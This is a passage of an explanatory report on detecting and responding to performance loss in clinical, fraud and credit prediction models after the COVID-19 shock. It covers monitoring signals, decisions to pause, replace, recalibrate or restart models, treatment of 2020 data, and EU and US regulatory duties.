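In the Australian replay, the choice of accuracy measure also mattered, because average AUROC gave little sign of errors that a manager planning beds would have noticed. The model's AUROC averaged 0.875 in the test years, higher than the 0.860 in training. But when the researchers added up the predicted probabilities to estimate how many beds the hospital would need, the estimate was wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day, or about 12% of the roughly 62 emergency patients admitted daily. The worst quarter was the first quarter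 of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major COVID-19 wave.

### A changed population and a stable model

A model can also keep working when its patients change. Doctors order blood cultures to check for bacteria in the blood, but most are negative and some are contaminated. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, tested a model that identifies patients who could safely go without a culture. It ran in the background at Amsterdam University Medical Centers from October 2021 to September 2022, and doctors did not see its predictions.

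Of the 3,035 visits, 328 involved COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data. The share of patients admitted to hospital moved outside its control limits, but AUROC, average precision and the Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome) stayed within theirs. AUROC averaged 0.78, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 in earlier tests. If the hospital had treated the change in the admission rate as a sign of failure, it would have withdrawn a working model.

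The yearly result is more convincing than the monthly charts. An average month had about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures. With numbers that small, three-standard-deviation limits for the AUROC would be roughly 0.63 and 0.93. One month had an AUROC of 0.68 without crossing the lower limit. If the true AUROC had fallen to 0.70, the chart would have raised an alarm in only about one month in ten. Over the whole year, the margin of error is about ±0.03, which rules out a large overall decline.

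The average of 0.78 doesn't rule out poor performance in COVID-19 patients. If their cultures were positive as often as everyone else's, they had about 44 positive results in the year, fewer than four a month. With so few, the average could have stayed at 0.78 even if the model had been useless for this group. The study also began 18 months after the first wave, so it did not test the charts on a sudden shock. Schinkel and colleagues caution that the model might not stay stable if the rate of positive cultures changed quickly.

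### Reports from users

A nurse who responds to a sepsis alert examines the patient and can judge within minutes whether the alert seems right. The nurse may also have information the model lacks, such as a positive test for a new virus. User reports can therefore arrive sooner than any measure of accuracy and, unlike a drift test, they concern the prediction itself.

They are unreliable mainly because users see alerts but seldom see missed cases. In the worked table of sepsis stays at the start, each of the 3,832 false alerts appeared on somebody's screen. The 399 missed cases were among 27,469 patients without an alert, or about one in 69.

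People who use a model for a long time can come to rely on it too much, and they are then unlikely to report what it misses. Finlayson and colleagues cite studies of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In some of these studies, radiologists performed worse with the software than without it.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* includes a 14-question checklist for recognising when a model may not be working well. The questions cover changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behavior. Most come with one task for the committee that oversees the models and another for frontline clinicians. For example, if laboratories introduce a new device, the committee should find out in advance and clinicians should report any change in how data are collected. For new diseases and other unexpected events, the committee should monitor performance and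 keep channels open for clinicians' reports.

The checklist appeared in July 2021, too late for the first wave, but it would have been quick to use. By mid-March 2020 a hospital could have answered yes to at least the questions about new diseases, disease incidence, patients' behavior and clinical practice, without collecting data or waiting for labels. However, the answers would have been the same for nearly every model in the hospital, so the committee could have used them to decide when to start checking models but not which model to check first.

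To use reports as a signal, an organisation needs to log each one with its date, the case and whether it concerns an alert or an omission. It can then set a limit, such as three reports in a week. If staff normally send one report every two weeks, three or more in the same week would happen by chance about once in 70 weeks. Counting the people who report is better than counting messages, because one annoyed user can send several. Finlayson and colleagues add that reporting must be easy and that staff should hear that someone has noted their concern. If they get no answer, they may stop reporting, and the log will look as if the problem has gone away.

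Organisations can also ask for reports that users would not think to send. For example, a hospital can have staff check the model's score whenever a patient deteriorates without an alert. The reports from Instacart's shoppers came close to the ideal in 2020 because they covered both correct and wrong predictions.

### Choosing signals for a particular model

The label delay determines which signal should come first:

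| Label delay | Main signal | Supporting signals |
|---|---|---|
| Hours or days (electricity load, emergency admissions) | Measured error | Inputs, to find the cause |
| Weeks (card fraud, sepsis confirmed by chart review) | Scores and alert rate, to trigger a reviewed sample | User reports |
| Months or years (death within 180 days, loan default) | Inputs, especially missing values, and the checklist | Outcomes over a shorter period, user reports |

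When outcomes arrive after long delays, the team should also track how others record them. Published guidance showed that "current" had changed its meaning in US credit files, which no drift test would have revealed.

The type of threshold determines what else to track:

| How the organisation uses the score | Signal to add |
|---|---|
| Alert above a fixed score | Alert rate, with the number of cases charted separately |
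| Alert for a fixed percentage of cases | The predicted probability at the cut-off |
| Sum of all predictions, as for beds | Predicted total minus actual total |
| Human review of uncertain cases | Error rate in a random sample of confident cases |

When the number of alerts is fixed, the signal to monitor is the predicted probability at the cut-off rather than the alert rate, because that probability still changes when all predicted risks rise or fall together.

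The team then has to set a limit for each signal. It can run the model and the chosen signals on at least one ordinary year of stored data, including a winter, and count the alarms. Suppose it has four weekly signals and enough staff to investigate two false alarms a year. That is 208 checks a year, so each signal can cross its limit in about 1% of ordinary weeks. If the figures follow a normal distribution and only increases matter, the limit is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. A team that adds another 16 signals has to raise every limit to keep the same workload, which slows detection for all of them.

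Next, the team can alter the stored data to imitate the smallest failure it wants to detect, such as missing blood tests for one patient in ten, and measure how long each signal takes to respond. A signal that takes longer than the label delay may still help explain a failure, but it can't give early warning, because measured accuracy will usually drop first.

The team should also decide in advance how to respond to each alarm. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (2026) notes that current guidance on monitoring in healthcare calls for this, and asks what action is justified when signals disagree. A reasonable rule is to review a sample of recent cases within a fixed number of days after an alarm from inputs, scores or the alert rate. The sample should include cases without an alert, and the team should decide beforehand how many errors in it would be too many.

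## Stopping, overriding, retraining and restarting a model

If a reviewed sample contains more errors than the team agreed to accept, someone has to decide whether the model keeps running while the team looks for the cause. That decision depends on what would happen without the model, since even a bad model may be better than none.

### Whether to stop

The bank in the earlier invented example stopped every unusually large first order from an online shop. In an ordinary week 50 of 500 such orders were fraudulent, and in lockdown 50 of 1,850. Suppose that each fraud the bank lets through costs $400, and each honest order it stops costs $30 in lost fees and goodwill. The bank could instead use a narrow rule that stops only orders to addresses with a record of fraud. The rule catches 32% of frauds and stops 10 honest orders in an ordinary week or 40 in lockdown. The errors then cost, per week:

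| | Ordinary week | Lockdown, fraud unchanged | Lockdown, fraud quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | $13,500 | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| Approve every order | $20,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Use the narrow rule | $13,900 | $14,800 | $55,600 |

Stopping an order is worthwhile only if the probability of fraud is above 30 / (400 + 30), or 7%. If fraud is unchanged during lockdown, the true probability is 2.7%, so the bank would do better to approve everything than to keep the model, and better still to use the rule.

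The bank won't know for weeks whether fraud has quadrupled, but it can decide anyway. If q is the probability that it has, the rule is cheaper than the model when:

14,800 + 40,800q < 54,000

This holds for any q below 96%. The rule saves a lot if fraud is unchanged and loses little if it has quadrupled. Approving everything is riskier and beats the model only if q is below 57%. If stopping an honest order cost only $10, rather than the amount assumed here, keeping the model would be cheaper than approving everything even with fraud unchanged, but the rule would still be cheapest.

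A hospital can't easily quantify the harm of a missed case of sepsis, but it can agree in advance on the lowest positive predictive value at which alerts are worth answering. Pausing a model helps mainly when the problem is false alarms. The Pennsylvania cancer model missed more of the patients who died, and pausing it would also have stopped the prompts for those it still identified. The clinics would have done better to keep it running and add a list of patients without recent blood tests.

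The person who decides whether to stop or override a model has to be available when the errors happen. In March 2020 traffic to the website of Ocado, a British online grocer, reached four times its previous peak, and the company's security software began to block shoppers as if they were attackers. Kahn (2020), in *This is not a drill*, reports that operations managers intervened to keep it from blocking customers. A committee that meets monthly could not have intervened in time. A sensible arrangement is to let a named person on each shift pause a model, as Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, and have a committee review the pause within a day or two.

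The model's developers should not decide alone, because they have an interest in keeping it running. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that the people who challenge a model have expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made. It also advises banks to look at risk across models that share data or assumptions. This matters in a shock like that of 2020, when one person may have to consider pausing several models in the same week. Jay Schuren, a data scientist at the software company DataRobot, suggested to Kahn that companies weigh the consequences of each model's errors. A badly placed advertisement does much less damage than sending $1 million of goods to a closed shop.

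### What replaces the model

The choice of replacement depends partly on how many staff are available. Suppose a hospital has 425 patients, about the average in the 24-hospital sepsis study, and a nurse needs 15 minutes to respond to an alert. A quick check of a patient without an alert takes five minutes. The alert rates for the two automated replacements are invented:

| | Checks per day | Staff time per day |
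|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary week (9% flagged) | 38 | 10 hours |
| Reserve model (12% flagged) | 51 | 13 hours |
| Simple rule (20% flagged) | 85 | 21 hours |
| Staff check every patient twice | 850 | 71 hours |

Checking everyone would take about nine extra eight-hour nursing shifts a day, at a time when many hospitals were short of staff. Full review is more realistic for a model that handles few cases, as the backlog at California's unemployment department showed.

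A simple rule is quick to introduce and easy to explain, but it can fail for the same reason as the model it replaces. The children's sepsis alert described earlier used fixed criteria, and its false-alert rate was still twice as high among children with COVID-19. If fever is no longer a reliable sign of sepsis, the replacement rule should not rely on it.

Schuren recommended keeping a second type of model that is less efficient in normal conditions but less likely to break in extreme ones. He also suggested replacing some inputs, such as using the percentage change in a price instead of the price itself. If a price jumps from $100 to $150 and stays there, it remains unlike the training data for months, but the percentage change returns to zero in the next period. Both suggestions come from a practitioner whose company sells tools for building models.

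A reserve model is worth switching to only if it is more accurate than the model it would replace, however little its own accuracy has changed. In the French electricity forecasts, the model whose accuracy fell less in lockdown was still less accurate than the other. Removing unstable inputs may not produce a better reserve either, since it did not help when Kolla and colleagues tried it on the veterans' risk score.

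An organisation should test its backup model in advance and run it in the background, because a model that has sat unused for three years may no longer work with current data. If the organisation has to use an untested model in an emergency, the Federal Reserve advises telling users about the model's limitations, restricting its use and monitoring it more closely.

### Correcting for a new outcome rate

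Pure label shift has an exact correction. Let π be the old outcome rate and π′ the new one. By Bayes' rule, a patient's old odds are π / (1 − π) multiplied by P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0). Label shift replaces π with π′ and leaves the second factor unchanged, so taking the logarithms of the old and new odds and subtracting gives:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[π′ / (1 − π′)] − ln[π / (1 − π)]

Every score therefore moves by the same amount on the log-odds scale. In the data from Kolla and colleagues, 3.89% of veterans died or entered hospital after the December 2018 scores and 2.97% after the December 2020 scores. The change is:

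ln(0.0297 / 0.9703) − ln(0.0389 / 0.9611) ≈ −0.28

A predicted 20% has odds of 0.25. Multiplying by e^−0.28, or 0.76, gives odds of 0.19, which is a probability of about 16%.

The old rate should be the one the model's scores reflect. The veterans' model was built on 2016 data with an outcome rate of 3.76%, and starting from that rate gives a change of −0.24. The correction is approximate whichever old rate is used, because 19 inputs had also shifted.

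Under concept shift, the same correction can do harm. In the invented hospital, where the risk changed only for patients with three signs of sepsis, the overall rate falls from 31% to 24%, which gives a change of −0.37:

| | Original prediction | After correction | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 12% | 9% | 12% |
| Two signs | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| Three signs | 88% | 84% | 20% |

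The correction moves the average prediction closer to the true rate, but it worsens two predictions that were right and hardly improves the one that was wrong.

The danger is greater if the hospital estimates the new outcome rate before it knows any outcomes. Under label shift, sensitivity and the false-alert rate don't change, so the alert rate is enough:

new outcome rate = (alert rate − false-alert rate) / (sensitivity − false-alert rate)

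The sepsis model in the worked table at the start had a sensitivity of 62% and a false-alert rate of 12.4%. If its alert rate rose from 14% to 18%, the formula would estimate that sepsis occurs in 11% of stays instead of 3.3%, and the correction would raise a predicted risk of 20% to 48%. But if the extra alerts came from feverish patients with a virus, sepsis would be no more common than before, and the correction would add many false alerts. Before applying the correction, a hospital should check a sample of confirmed cases and non-cases to see whether each group still looks as it did.

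### Recalibrating, retraining and weighting recent data

Recalibration fits a new curve from a model's scores to observed outcomes without changing the model's weights. Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones, such as the spread of telehealth. This advice is hard to apply to the spring of 2020, when the shift was large but nobody knew how long it would last.

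Whether recalibration is enough depends on the kind of shift as well as its size. The usual recalibration methods are Platt scaling, which fits an intercept and a slope, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve. Both preserve the order of the scores. In the invented hospital, patients with three signs now have a lower risk than those with two, so no rising curve can be right for both groups. At best it gives both about 29%, and only retraining can reverse their order.

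Retraining needs far more data. The table assumes an outcome rate of 3% and a model with 75 weights:

| Method | What the team estimates | Recent cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Label-shift correction | The outcome rate, to within half a point | About 4,500 |
| Platt scaling | Intercept and slope, from 200 outcomes | About 7,000 |
| Retraining on recent data | 75 weights, from ten outcomes each | About 25,000 |

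The figures of 200 outcomes and ten outcomes per weight are rough rules of thumb, and complex models often need more. A hospital with 1,000 cases a week would have to wait almost six months, plus the label delay, before it had enough data to retrain.

Weighting by recency is a compromise that keeps old cases but counts them less. If a case's weight halves every eight weeks, the weighted data are as informative as about 23,000 equally weighted cases, nearly enough to fit 75 model weights. But four weeks after a sudden change, cases from before the change still carry 71% of the total weight. A half-life of two weeks reduces that share to 25%, but the data are then only as informative as about 5,800 equally weighted cases, including about 175 outcomes.

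Recency weighting is therefore better suited to changes that take months. Instacart shortened its training window within weeks because shoppers constantly reported on items, and the French forecasters could adjust ten weights because they learned the true load every day. A hospital that predicts a rare outcome may have to keep its reserve model or rule running until it has recorded enough outcomes.

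### When to restart

Before restarting, the team runs the corrected model silently on live cases, without showing staff its scores. The team should set the accuracy limits before looking at any results, or it may settle for whatever accuracy the model achieves.

Suppose a hospital requires a positive predictive value above 10%, and the corrected model's true value is 14%. Reviewing about 390 of the model's silent alerts gives an 80% chance of confirming that the value is above 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. At 38 alerts a day, collecting that many takes about ten days, plus the time to establish the outcomes. The hospital must also review patients without an alert, because a model can reach a high positive predictive value by flagging only the most obvious cases.

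The limit for restarting should be stricter than the limit for stopping. If a hospital stops the alerts when positive predictive value falls below 10% and restarts them when it rises above 10%, chance could switch them on and off every few weeks. Stopping at 8% and restarting at 10% makes this less likely. A restart can also begin on one ward or with a small share of customers. American Express took this approach when it introduced its delayed fraud model to 10% of cardholders.

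A repaired model can fail again when restrictions ease. In the French electricity test, the adjustment based on Italian data helped in the first month of lockdown, but in the following weeks the adjusted model's error was almost twice the unadjusted model's.

Every correction should therefore have an expiry date, and the original model should keep running in the background so the team can compare the two. Reopening dates and the end of payment relief are usually public in advance, so a team can schedule an extra review for the week after each instead of waiting for a signal to cross its limit. For a loan model, the first useful outcomes will come later, once borrowers have had time to miss payments.

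### What to do with data from 2020

Once conditions settle, a team training a new model has to decide whether to keep, drop or mark the 2020 data. Schuren described this choice in March 2020. Keeping the data might prepare the model for a similar crisis, or might lead the model to treat the crisis as normal.

Suppose a shop sells 100 packs of toilet paper in each of 48 weeks and 300 in each of four panic weeks. If it keeps all the data, average weekly demand is 115 packs. If it drops the panic weeks, the average is 100. It can also mark them with an input D, which is 1 in a panic week and 0 otherwise:

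demand = 100 + 200 × D

The model forecasts 100 packs for an ordinary week, and the shop still has an estimate of what another panic would add. A single mark can raise or lower all predictions, but it can't represent a change in how one input relates to the outcome. If the team lets the mark alter the effect of every input, an ordinary regression gives the same weights for normal times as if the team had dropped the marked data.

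There are few direct tests of these options, and the electricity competition of early 2021 comes closest. Giving data from the first lockdown as much weight as last week's made most of the models worse than leaving them unchanged, while gradually reducing the weight of older data made them better. This is good evidence against keeping the 2020 data at full weight for a model that has to follow recent load. The published comparison has no version with the lockdown months removed, so it does not show whether reducing their weight is better than dropping them. DoorDash found that a full year of training data worked better than eight weeks, but in 2020 that tested whether to keep data from before the pandemic. A decisive test would train the same model with the lockdown data at full weight, with its weight gradually reduced, and with it removed, then compare the results on data from 2022 or later.

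Dropping records dated 2020 does not remove all of that year's data, because later records can include it. The veterans' risk score uses most laboratory results and vital signs from the previous year, and telephone consultations from the previous two, so a record dated December 2021 still contains consultations from 2020. To exclude that year, a team has to check how far back each input reaches.

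Payment relief hid missed payments in credit data from 2020, so a lender should either restore the real payment history from its own accounts before training on those outcomes or leave them out. A team that drops 2020 from training can still use it as a test set to see how its new model would behave in a similar shock.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to stop a failing model. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to monitor it. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This duty suits a sudden shift well because it is triggered by a suspected risk rather than a scheduled review. The article sets no numerical limit for accuracy, which leaves organisations to set their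 own.

This duty does not yet apply. A law in force since 27 July 2026 moved most obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The earlier date applies to credit scoring and the later one to medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In general, the Act applies to a system already on the market by its date only if the system's design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore use an old credit model for years without the duty to suspend it, though this may depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

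*Chapter IX* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to continuously collect experience from their use, following a written plan, so that they can identify any need for immediate correction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. White & Case note that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, and this duty is in Chapter IX. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part, so it is doubtful that anyone could enforce the duty before those rules apply.

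US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new guidance ties monitoring to changes in products, clients, data and market conditions, and lists overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses. It therefore allows for a sudden shift, but sets no deadline for responding and no fixed interval for review. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, repeats that community banks need not validate their models every year. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable, although regulators can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

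For medical software in the United States, monitoring after deployment is less settled. Kolla and colleagues list the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) among the bodies that have called for monitoring frameworks. In 2025 the researchers were still proposing regular audits, modelled on the FDA's mandatory surveillance of drugs, and official limits on acceptable drift. They also want hospitals to alert users in real time when a loss of performance could harm care. A 2022 amendment to US medical device law lets the FDA approve a manufacturer's planned changes in advance, so that the manufacturer can make them without a new application. That suits routine recalibration, but a manufacturer could hardly have planned in 2019 for COVID-19's effect on its model.

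The most explicit US text on suspending a system is a framework the OCC issued to its examiners in November 2026. It covers procedures to suspend AI systems and reverse harmful actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Examiners may also consider whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC describes it as more applicable to generative AI and autonomous agents. Ordinary credit and fraud models remain under the April guidance, which has no comparable passage on suspending a model.
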